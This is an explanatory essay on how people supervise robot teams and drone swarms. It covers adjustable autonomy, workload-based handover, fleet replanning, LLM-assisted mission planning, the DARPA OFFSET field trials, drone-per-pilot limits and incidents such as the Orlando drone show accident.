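Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken his level descriptions more seriously than expected. In a report on networked military operations, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan listed choosing appropriate levels of automation as one of ten challenges for human supervision. The levels are easier to defend as a vocabulary for comparing designs than as a rule for choosing one.

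This defence is weakest on prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the automation researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Teamwork and trust probably matter too. Jamieson and Skraaning also note that Fitts and colleagues called for a research programme to collect the performance data needed to compare people with machines, but that such data were still lacking decades later.

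More recent work treats function allocation as a comparison of several possible designs. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review that reached this conclusion, and argues that the comparison should include trust and how people divide work among themselves. For a robot search, that would mean testing different combinations of operators and automation, instead of choosing the automation first and then the number of operators.

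The best division of work may depend on the task. Wang and colleagues note that thoroughness may matter more than covering a wide area in tasks such as clearing mines. Automatic path planning may suit a rescue service that can search a building again, even if operators overlook more victims on camera, but it may not suit a mine-clearing team that gets only one pass.

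## Does it help to change the division of work during a mission?

The best division of work can also change during a mission. Robots that search open halls well on their own may make little progress in a collapsed wing, where a person would choose better routes. The operator could leave them alone in the halls and direct them in the wing.

Suppose the robots on their own search 3 rooms per minute in the halls and 1 per minute in the wing, but search 2 per minute in either place when an operator directs them. They spend 20 minutes in the halls and 10 in the wing.

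| Arrangement | Rooms searched |
|---|---|
| Operator directs the robots throughout | 60 |
| Robots decide throughout | 70 |
| Operator takes over in the wing | 80 |

If taking over uses as much time as searching one room, the last total drops to 79. If the damage is scattered and the operator has to change over ten times, it drops to 70, and leaving the robots alone would have been just as good.

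In this example, changing the division of work during the mission gains 20 rooms over manual control, but half of that gain comes from automation alone. An experiment therefore has to compare a flexible arrangement with the best fixed one, whereas many studies compare it only with manual control.

### Who makes the change?

In adjustable autonomy, either the operators or the robots can change how much the robots do by themselves during a mission.

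| Who can make the change | Who notices that it is needed | Who decides | How the other side learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | The operator, from the cameras and the map | The operator | The robots receive a command |
| The system | A program, from a fault or a measure of workload | The program | The operator gets a message or sees the display change |
| Either (mixed initiative) | Whoever detects the problem first | Either, with a rule for conflicts | Each side has to inform the other |

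When only the operator can change the division of work, an overloaded operator may be too busy to notice that a change would help. A program doesn't have this problem, but it reacts only to what it measures. Mixed initiative, where either the operator or the program can make the change, can address both problems, but it requires more messages and may cause conflicts.

The coordination software Machinetta combines these ideas. Every robot and person has a program called a proxy, and the proxies divide the work among themselves. A proxy makes most decisions itself but can pass one to a person. For example, if the job is to rescue someone from a burning building, the proxy can leave the decision to the human rescuer who would have to go in.

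### Taking over a search robot

*Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* describes a 2006 experiment in which Wang, Lewis and Scerri used Machinetta. Fourteen people each searched a simulated damaged building with three robots, spending 20 minutes in each of two modes. In manual mode, the robots stopped after every command. In automatic mode, they planned their own paths and shared their plans to avoid searching the same region twice.

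Operators could still take over a robot in automatic mode, and the robot planned a new path when they finished. This made the mode a form of mixed initiative, although the robots were a team, not a swarm.

People found more victims in automatic mode (p = 0.044) and explored more of the building (p = 0.002). Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which are used to detect a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.088 for victims, so the evidence that people found more of them is fairly weak.

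Operators spent about the same amount of time on control in both modes. In automatic mode, they steered less during each visit to a robot and switched between robots more often. Operators who switched more often found more victims, and the number of switches accounted for just under half of the variation in victims found. This doesn't prove that switching helps, because skilled operators may both switch more and find more victims.

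Operators who gave very few or very many movement commands found fewer victims than those who gave a moderate number. Six of the 14 said they trusted the automation and changed the robots' plans only when they had time. These six found more victims than the others (p = 0.05, again one-tailed), but people who trusted the automation also reported handling the interface better.

Wang, Lewis and Scerri caution against crediting the gains to coordination alone, because automatic mode also added path planning. Their experiment also had no condition without an operator, but Wang and Lewis (2007) included one in *Human Control for Cooperating Robot Teams*. In that study, mixed-initiative teams found more victims and searched wider areas than teams that were manually controlled or fully autonomous throughout.

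*Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms* (Walker et al., 2013) reports a similar finding for a simulated swarm. Operators could let an automatic rule disperse the robots or send them to waypoints by hand, and mixing the two worked better than either alone. Dispersion suits open ground, and waypoints let operators send robots to places the rule would miss. The gain may come from having both methods available, even if operators don't switch at the best moments.

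### Calling plays

Operators can also delegate a whole manoeuvre by name, as a coach in American football calls a play. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (2005) reports three experiments in which Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested this with RoboFlag, a simulated game where two teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. The operator chose a play, and the robots worked out the movements.

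In one experiment, operators performed better when they could use both plays and manual waypoints than with only one of them, though their workload rose slightly. Another experiment varied how much detail operators could specify and whether they could assign plays to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight.

One possible reason is that operators need time to choose a method. Suppose each robot runs for 100 seconds and then needs 12 seconds of attention. Eight robots need 96 seconds of attention in every 112, so the operator can just keep up. If choosing between a play and waypoints adds 3 seconds per robot, eight robots need 120 seconds in every 115, which is more than the operator has. Four robots need only 60, including the time to choose.

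### Letting workload decide

If a busy operator doesn't have enough attention to choose, a program could choose instead. It would estimate the operator's workload, take over a task when the workload gets too high, and return it later. The alerts that moved operators on after 30 seconds with one robot were a crude version of this, based on elapsed time instead of workload.

In *Adaptive Human-Swarm Interaction based on Workload Measurement using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy*, Abioye, Landowska and colleagues (2024) proposed an interface that adapts to the operator's workload, as estimated from brain activity. The technique shines light through the scalp to detect changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain, and a machine-learning program would estimate workload from the signal. The researchers expected this to lower workload and improve performance, but their proposal does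 not show that it would.

Hunt and colleagues found that workload can stay high after a flock shrinks, so counting the robots would not be enough to decide when to return a task. A program that returned a task as soon as two robots had left could do so too early.

Even a fairly accurate measure of operator workload would often trigger unnecessary changes. Suppose a program checks once a minute whether the operator is overloaded and is right 80 percent of the time. In an hour with 6 overloaded minutes, it would detect about 5 of them. It would also give a false alarm in about 11 of the other 54 minutes, so more than two thirds of the changes it triggers would be unnecessary.

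The program can also keep taking over a job and handing it back. Suppose it takes over navigation when the operator's workload score passes 70, and this lowers the score from 75 to 55. If it returns navigation whenever the score is below 70, the score climbs to 75 again and the cycle repeats. Returning navigation only when the score falls below 40 prevents this, but the operator then has to wait until the mission gets quieter to get it back.

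The better evidence for system-triggered changes comes from measuring the operator's performance instead of a brain signal. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser, 2009), people supervised simulated aircraft and ground vehicles while watching for changes on a map. Some trials had no automation, some had automatic target recognition throughout, and in others the program turned it on only if the operator was missing too many changes.

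In one experiment, a recognition program reduced workload and improved situation awareness compared with manual control, both when it ran throughout and when it came on only as needed. People noticed more changes and had a lower workload when it came on only as needed. Unlike many other experiments, this one included a fixed arrangement for comparison, but its vehicles were not a swarm.

For some tasks, stress may be a poor trigger for handing planning to a program. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* describes an experiment with 18 volunteers whose heart rate and skin conductance rose when a plan failed. A program that took over planning whenever stress rose would do so just when its own plans had stopped working. The researchers used these readings to study the operators, not to control the system.

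### Changing the plans of a whole fleet

With a large fleet, one new order may mean rearranging many robots. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides this work into three layers. The operator at the top makes requests, a planner in the middle forms teams and assigns them tasks, and the robots at the bottom coordinate their movements within each team.

The operator can make four kinds of request:

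- start a new mission
- cancel a mission
- change a mission's deadline or priority
- assign particular robots to a mission

The planner revises its assignments on request. It also revises them without a request when the robots have finished more than half of the planned tasks or when a team reports that it can't carry out its plan, which makes the system a form of mixed initiative. The operator sees the changes on a map and a set of timelines.

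HECTOR normally plans only six tasks ahead. Removing this limit barely changed the length of the whole mission (182 seconds instead of 184), but it raised the average time to complete a task after its release from 35 seconds to 77. The longest planning step rose from less than a second to almost seven minutes. A detailed plan for every task is therefore slow to change.

Tasks already under way continue after most changes. In one simulation with 80 robots, the operator raised the priority of a surveillance task after 15 seconds. The team already doing another surveillance task continued, and the planner formed new teams for the waiting tasks. This avoids wasting work in progress. Similarly, a swarm operator may do better to let the swarm settle after one command before giving the next.

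At 140 seconds, the operator gave two conflicting orders. One raised the priority of a task, and the other sent away ten robots that the task needed. The system displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to pick one order, and the operator kept the priority change. Without this prompt, the operator might have assumed that the robots would carry out both orders.

HECTOR's 80 robots completed 32 tasks in about three minutes, and replanning took 0.36 seconds on average. Wang and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, without volunteers, and did not measure workload. The robots are a multi-robot team with a central planner, not a swarm in the strict sense. They come closest to swarm behaviour when pursuing moving targets, because they change groups by comparing costs with nearby robots.

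### Rules about time

HECTOR and the language-model system both use linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. It adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so it can express rules such as "the power stays on until a robot reaches the switch".

In the language-model system, experts wrote rules for emergencies at a chemical plant. The rule for a high-voltage electrical fire is:

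high-voltage fire → (inspect ∧ ◇(cut power ∧ ◇ extinguish))

The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ◇ means "eventually". The rule is that if there is a high-voltage fire, the robots inspect it, later cut the power, and extinguish the fire after that. A program can check any sequence of actions against the rule.

| Actions after the robots find the fire | Does the sequence satisfy the rule? |
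|---|---|
| Inspect, cut power, extinguish | Yes |
| Inspect, extinguish, cut power | No |
| Inspect, extinguish, cut power, extinguish | Yes |

The last sequence satisfies the rule even though a robot sprays equipment that is still live. The rule requires the robots to extinguish the fire after cutting the power, but it doesn't forbid them from trying earlier as well. Another clause, such as "do not extinguish until the power is cut", would prevent that. HECTOR's simulated missions contain such a clause, which rules out capturing targets until the robots have done the surveillance.

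A logical check can therefore guarantee only what the experts have written. In this case, the emergency plan offers foam as an alternative to cutting the power, but the formula always requires cutting the power.

Software checks the plan by turning each rule into an automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows. Each finished task moves the automaton along an arrow, and the robots satisfy the rule when it reaches a finishing state. If no route leads from the current state to a finishing state, the plan can no longer satisfy the rule.

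### From a fire report to a plan

The language-model system would handle such a fire in roughly these steps:

1. A drone photographs the fire and a recognition program labels it. The operator can correct the label. In one example from the researchers, the program labelled a disinfectant as a fire extinguisher, and a rescue would have failed if an expert hadn't corrected it.
2. A planner uses the rules to work out which tasks must come first. It puts rescuing people before fighting fires, and then gives the fire to a group of robots with suitable skills.
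3. The language model receives the task, the robots' skills and the most similar case from a library of emergency plans. It might propose inspecting the fire, switching off the power, spraying foam and monitoring the result. The operator can accept this plan or ask for changes by text or voice.
4. Another program assigns the steps. Only the legged robots can operate switches, for example, while drones and several ground vehicles can spray.
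5. During the mission, software follows the robots' progress through the automaton and keeps dependent tasks in the right order.

Robots can also prompt a change of plan. In one simulated gas fire, the first plan required a metal mesh. A drone searched for two minutes without finding one, so the system switched to water. The operator can help with such searches by drawing an area on the map where the robots should look.

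The logic checks the order of the tasks, not whether a robot can physically perform them. The researchers admit that actions such as fetching water may be too difficult for today's robots. They also assume continuous communication, so the current system would not help much with the five robots that drifted out of radio range in the office building.

### Tests with people and tests in simulation

The 18 volunteers, of whom three were experts, planned missions both manually and with the system. The researchers report these averages:

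| Measure | Manual planning | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with the robots | 3.49 | 0.79 |
| Planning time for non-experts (seconds) | 101 | 48 |
| Quality of the plan (score) | 7.9 | 9.0 |

Workload on the NASA questionnaire was 49 percent lower with the system, and stress was 11.2 percent lower. In their abstract, the researchers describe the 49 percent figure as a drop in physiological stress, but in the results they attribute it to the questionnaire.

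The volunteers clearly had an easier job than with manual planning. But the comparison can't show whether changing the division of work helped, because the volunteers didn't try a version with a fixed division.

In a separate simulation with 40 robots, the system completed 96 percent of its tasks, while the best competing program completed 76 percent. The system finished an average of 72.6 tasks, compared with 31.3 for the next best program. These gains are over other planning software, so they don't show what the person contributed.

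A more direct test was to remove human verification, which lowered the number of completed tasks from 97.6 to 57.4 and the quality of the plans from 9.8 to 5.9. The three expert volunteers also intervened more often than the others (1.1 times against 0.3) and produced better plans (9.8 against 9.0). Both results suggest that human corrections helped, though three experts are too few to show how much expertise matters.

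The system can still keep an operator very busy. In an 11-minute simulation, one person made 140 inputs, or about one every five seconds. In a ten-minute trial with real robots, three operators supervised only eight robots in a model plant of 16 by 14 metres, and each intervened about 16 times. Participants rated their workload in this trial at 3.3, compared with 7.5 under manual control. The trial shows that the system can run on real robots, but it did not test whether one person could direct 40 of them.

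### Losing track of who is in charge

The main objection to changing the division of work is that people may lose track of it. Aviation researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods described this problem in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). A pilot may give a command that is right for one autopilot mode while the autopilot is in another.

One feature of the 2006 search experiment could cause such an error. When an operator drove a robot in automatic mode, control returned to the robot after six seconds without input. This rule keeps forgotten robots from standing idle, but six seconds is a short time to look at a cluttered room. An operator who stopped a robot in a doorway and studied the camera picture for eight seconds could find the robot driving away.

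Large fleets can make it harder to keep track of which robots are on which team. In HECTOR's three-minute simulation, the planner formed 49 teams, or about one every four seconds. No operator could remember the members of each. This may not matter if the operator thinks only about missions, but it does when a robot gets stuck and the operator has to find out what it was doing and what depended on it.

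The experiments only partly support the objection. The flexible RoboFlag interface raised workload slightly, and its advantage disappeared with eight robots. In the 2009 experiment, however, operators had better situation awareness when a program switched target recognition on as needed than under manual control. That program took over a single, clearly defined task, so the result may not apply to a system that constantly changes the robots' routes and teams.

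Designers can reduce confusion by letting robots finish tasks they have started, but this can delay urgent work. In the trial with real robots, a ground vehicle found an injured person after 420 seconds. Its group had no robot that could do the rescue, so the system gave it to another group, which was fighting a fire. The rescue began only after that fire was out, at 490 seconds, although the system's rules put rescues before fires. An operator in charge of the second group would need to see at once that a rescue was waiting and be able to interrupt the firefighting.

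In a strict swarm, taking over even one robot can affect the others. Kolling and colleagues note that the members of a swarm probably couldn't work successfully on their own. If an operator drives one away, its neighbours may follow it or lose contact with each other. The operator therefore needs to know whether the other robots still treat it as a member of the swarm.

With more operators, more people could change the division of work. When orders conflict, HECTOR prompts the operator to choose which one to follow. If the orders came from different operators, the system would also need a rule for which operator to prompt.

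## What happens outside the laboratory?

The largest field trials with one person in charge of many robots were part of OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. At its last exercise, in November 2021, two teams, led by Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, sent air and ground vehicles into a mock town of about 45 buildings at Fort Campbell. The vehicles had to gather information, find important targets and secure them.

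Printed markers stood for enemies, bombs and clues, and some had Bluetooth transmitters that could disable a vehicle. The vehicles therefore never had to recognise a real person or bomb, which made their search easier and left the operators with fewer doubtful sightings to judge.

### What the operator commanded

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the Northrop Grumman team's system. By the end of the exercise, one operator with a laptop and mouse controlled 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

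The operator drew on a map instead of steering. One opening plan had three steps:

1. Three fixed-wing aircraft scan a large area from above.
2. A minute later, quadcopters scan three smaller areas.
3. After another minute, ground vehicles drive to two zones along routes the operator has drawn.

The plan took nine commands and 14 drawn items, such as areas and routes. Software divided the work among the vehicles and planned their paths. Quadcopters with low batteries flew to a landing point the operator had marked. The operator also had to mark the town's trees as no-go zones, because the trees were not on the map.

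Taranta and colleagues write that their system is more accurately described as a multi-robot system than a swarm. A central program organised the vehicles, and if that program failed, the operator could no longer command them. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about robots that coordinate only through local rules.

The search went well. In one run, 100 vehicles detected 600 of the planted objects in about 20 minutes. But the ground vehicles couldn't determine their position precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly took part only in the first of the mission's four phases, deploying the vehicles and gathering information.

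Hardware faults and missing automation sometimes left the operator with no new task that the swarm could do, so vehicles stood idle. A second operator would not have fixed this, because the vehicles were not idle for lack of operator attention.

### The people around the operator

The operator had plenty of help.

| Person | Job |
|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Planned the mission and decided what to do next |
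| Swarm operator | Turned the plan into commands |
| Health engineer | Watched the network and the condition of individual vehicles |
| Field operations officer | Organised launch, recovery, repairs and safety |
| 8 or 9 support staff | Placed, watched and recovered the vehicles |
| Network engineer | Helped with the radio equipment |

That makes 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, or about 13 vehicles per person. If we count only the three people at the control station (the commander, the operator and the health engineer), it is 58 vehicles per person.

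Some of these jobs exist because the batteries were small and tests need safety staff. Taranta and colleagues expect swarms to need less field support as the technology matures. Without the commander and the health engineer, however, the operator would also have to choose the next objective and investigate faulty vehicles.

The team arrived at these roles over several exercises, and each role reflects how much one person could handle. It split the work by type of job, much as Lewis and colleagues had suggested in 2009, rather than giving each person a share of the vehicles.

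The Raytheon team also relied on people in the field to swap drone batteries and keep watch for safety. To revive drones that a simulated enemy had disabled, someone had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device, which was not safe until many drones had landed.

### Measuring the commander's workload

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports workload measurements from the Raytheon team. The team's commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a model of the town, and could launch parts of a prepared plan or give new orders, such as to watch a particular building. A central program usually chose suitable vehicles nearby, and the vehicles planned their own routes.

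Two people took turns as commander. A chest strap recorded their heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded their speech, and a meter recorded the noise around them. Every five seconds, software combined these readings into a workload score out of 100. Adams and colleagues counted a score of 60 or more as overload.

Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores were in the overload range. At five seconds each, that is about 31 minutes in 17 hours, or 3.1 percent. (The paper gives 3.2 percent, apparently because it divides by the number of normal scores instead of all of them.)

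The share differed a lot between shifts, and not in line with the number of vehicles. The table shows five of the twelve.

| Shift | Vehicles planned | Share of scores in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00, indoors | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 13 November, 14:30 | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 16 November, 10:00, with visitors | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 27 real | 2.3% |
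| 18 November, 13:30, two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% (one commander measured) |

The highest share came from a shift in a hotel conference room with 26 simulated vehicles. The shifts also differed in their missions, commanders and technical faults, so the table can't show that adding vehicles is harmless. It does suggest that other factors mattered more than the number of vehicles.

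The workload scores have serious problems. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed average for visual workload, taken from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The visual score was therefore the same however much a commander had to look at. The noise meter failed for long periods, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. Stress also seems to have raised the estimates of physical workload, since it affects heart rate and breathing.

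Both commanders had been developing the system since 2017 and normally used its interface for several hours a week. The results show that two experts could do this job without being overloaded most of the time, but not how a newly trained operator would cope.

### What overloaded the commanders

The longest overload, on 17 November, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network kept failing while the commander was trying to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles, and no real ones were flying. Later in the same shift, some drones began falling from the sky in strong wind while the commander's display wasn't receiving their positions.

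On 16 November, when important visitors were watching, the team launched as many vehicles as possible at once. Vehicles that launch together tend to block each other, and each then tries to find its own way out. The commander normally waits for them to do this, but this time stepped in early to get them moving, which accounted for the overload in the first five minutes. During the 35-minute visit, 16 percent of the scores were in the overload range, compared with 5 percent afterwards.

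Both commanders also said that choosing individual vehicles added to their workload. In some shifts they had to do this because the automatic program didn't distinguish between real and simulated drones, so the effort was again proportional to the number of vehicles. One commander described feeling "red lined" when he or she had to pick out only simulated drones in the launch area, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety staff there.

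### Two commanders at once

On the last afternoon, the two commanders worked together for the first time, one in charge of the west side of the team's area and the other in charge of the east. They could talk, but neither could see the other's orders until the system had sent them.

One commander said the arrangement lowered the workload, and trusted the second to manage the other side. The second commander found the work harder because there was more talking in the room, the two had to warn each other about possible conflicts, and it was difficult to tell whose orders had caused an event near the boundary.

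The researchers measured only the first commander, who was not overloaded. That commander also spent part of the shift waiting while the team dealt with network failures, and the second commander handled the mission plan. The lack of overload is therefore weak evidence that the second person helped. The disagreement between the two is more informative because it shows that relief for one partner can come with extra work for the other.

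### Why 174 to 1 is not a fan-out

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* gives the result as a ratio of robots to people. The demonstration shows only that one person commanded that many vehicles on that occasion, which is not enough to establish a fan-out.

Under the basic fan-out formula, a fan-out of 174 means that a robot can run alone for 173 times as long as the operator needs to help it. If helping took 10 seconds, every vehicle would have to run alone for about 29 minutes, but the Raytheon team's drones had to land for new batteries after 10 to 20 minutes. The operator gave orders to whole groups rather than attending to each vehicle in turn, while software handled the routine problems and other people dealt with the batteries and repairs.

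The number of vehicles used during a shift can be much higher than the number working at any moment. During the two-hour shift with visitors, the Raytheon commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated. They weren't all active at once, because drones landed for batteries and simulated enemies disabled others.

To measure fan-out, researchers would have to set a standard for a mission, repeat the mission with, say, 50, 100 and 150 vehicles, and find the number at which the result stops meeting the standard. They would also have to keep the number of support staff fixed, or count it. At Fort Campbell the number of vehicles varied, but so did the missions, the weather and the faults.

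The demonstration still supports a narrower claim, that a person using group commands can send out more vehicles than the earlier estimate of 8 to 12 robots per operator. Taranta and colleagues cite that estimate as a reason to give up controlling robots directly.

### One pilot and four drones

Civilian rules allow far fewer drones per pilot. Under its standard rules for small drones, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a waiver before one pilot may fly several at once, according to a 2020 copy of its *What is a Waiver?*. Police forces and other public agencies can also fly under separate rules, for which the FAA has sped up its waivers.

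In March 2026, the drone maker Skydio announced that 12 US public safety agencies had received approval for one pilot to operate up to four of its drones. Las Vegas police had received the first such approval in September 2025. According to DroneXL (2026), the announcement did not include the specific conditions of each waiver.

The FAA's limit on drones per pilot varies and can exceed four. Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* reports a company's announcement that its waiver allows six security drones per pilot. Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* says the FAA reviews public safety requests case by case and typically limits them to about four drones, depending partly on the automation.

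Skydio's sponsored article *The BVLOS revolution continues* describes drones that fly beyond the pilot's line of sight (BVLOS). Each drone finds its own way to an address and returns by itself when its battery is low or it loses its connection. With one click, the pilot can pause all the drones, make them descend or send them home. The pilot can also take manual control of any one of them.

In some of Skydio's examples, the pilot's attention stays mostly on one drone, which is much easier than searching with four. In one, a second drone replaces a drone whose battery is running out, so the pilot never loses sight of the emergency. In another, the pilot sends a drone to a new call while the last one flies home. Skydio makes the drones, and its article includes no measurements of pilots' workload.

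A low limit on drones per pilot makes sense if the pilot may have to take over. Suppose each drone needs manual control a tenth of the time, independently of the others. Two or more will need it at the same moment about 5 percent of the time with four drones, and 26 percent with ten. A drone left unattended at Fort Campbell might hit an empty building, but over a city it might hit someone.

These police drones are largely independent, so they are not a swarm. If one pilot is already using all four, a second pilot could run another four with little need to coordinate, as long as the drones don't share airspace.

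### Manual control at the end of the flight

Ukrainian soldiers have begun using group control to deliver supplies. InternetUA's *Групове керування дронами* (2026) relays a regional recruitment office's description of how it works. The operator marks a destination on a map, and the system plans a route for each drone. The drones take off one after another, fly without GPS and avoid each other. The operator takes manual control only for the final part of each flight.

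In that last stage, one person can fly only one drone by hand at a time. Suppose each round trip takes 30 minutes, including two minutes of manual control. One operator can then complete at most 30 deliveries an hour, however many drones there are. Each drone makes two trips an hour, so 15 drones would keep the operator busy all the time, and a sixteenth would not increase deliveries.

The drones must also arrive at the right intervals. If three arrive together, the third must wait four minutes in the air while the operator lands the others. Launching them in turn helps prevent this, but wind or a detour can still bring them together.

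The recruitment office says one battalion doubled the cargo it delivered by drone within a month. This fits the idea that one operator can now keep several drones in use, but the office has an interest in reporting good news. The article also doesn't compare the number of drones or staff before and after the increase.

The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes a system from the Ukrainian company Swarmer in which one operator controls a scout drone and two bombers. The bombers attack automatically, but the operator still has to find targets one at a time with the scout. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones.

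According to the same article, even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it. Software that lets one operator fly three drones doesn't remove the need to charge, load and repair them. If those jobs already limit the number of flights, adding another operator won't increase that number.

In March 2026, Chinese state television gave a much higher figure when it showed a system called Atlas, which it said let one person control up to 96 drones. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* points out that nobody has independently verified this. Each launch vehicle carries 48 drones, so the figure may reflect the capacity of two vehicles more than the number of drones one person can control.

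### A mistake that reaches every drone

Some failures begin before the robots take off. On 21 December 2024, drones fell during a holiday light show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the accident in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, whose findings may change.

The show used 500 drones. According to WDBO's *NTSB report reveals what led to Lake Eola drone show mishap*, five minutes before the start, five of them failed to accept their launch data. The crew restarted the fleet's software, which seemed to solve the problem. But it had not sent the drones the file with the launch settings, and DroneXL (2025) reports that the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees.

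If a show turns seven degrees about a fixed point, a drone 100 metres from that point ends up about 12 metres from its intended place. iHeart's *NTSB Out With Report On Orlando Holiday Drone Crash* (2025) adds that the drones flew too close to the audience and that the safety boundary had a margin of five metres instead of one.

The drones in a light show follow preprogrammed paths, so this wasn't a true swarm. The accident can still show how one setup error affects a whole group. Even a swarm that can cope with a few faulty robots isn't protected if every robot starts with the same wrong settings.

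The error would also have been hard to see from the drones' positions relative to each other, since a rotated formation keeps its shape. More pilots watching the same display might all have missed it. A person who checked the settings separately before take-off would have had a better chance of catching it. The operating company, Sky Elements, proposed similar measures: more preparation time, someone on call to verify procedures, and more training.

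### When many robots ask for help at once

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo later explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that some cars had to wait for an answer.

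The taxis drive independently and are not a swarm, but their requests had the same cause. Staff who can easily handle the usual number of requests may fall far behind when one event affects every car.

Suppose a company has 300 taxis and ten operators who can each answer two questions a minute, for a total of 20 a minute. If each taxi normally sends one question an hour, five arrive each minute and the operators easily keep up. If a power cut then makes every taxi send a question after each five minutes of driving, 60 arrive each minute at first. The backlog grows until only 100 taxis are driving and 200 are stopped, each waiting about ten minutes for an answer.

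| Staff | Taxis driving | Taxis standing still | Average stop (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| 20 | 200 | 100 | 2.5 |

A shared queue doesn't solve this, because nobody is free to take the waiting requests. Doubling the staff helps a great deal, since each question can be answered separately and the staff don't need to coordinate. However, the company would be paying ten extra people to wait for a rare event. Letting the taxis cross a dark junction without asking would remove the queue, but also the human check.

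The calculation leaves out how a stopped taxi affects traffic. A taxi that stops at a junction can block the cars behind it, including taxis that don't need help. If staff answer requests strictly in order, a line of cars may be stuck behind a taxi whose request came late, so staff also need to see which taxi is blocking the others.
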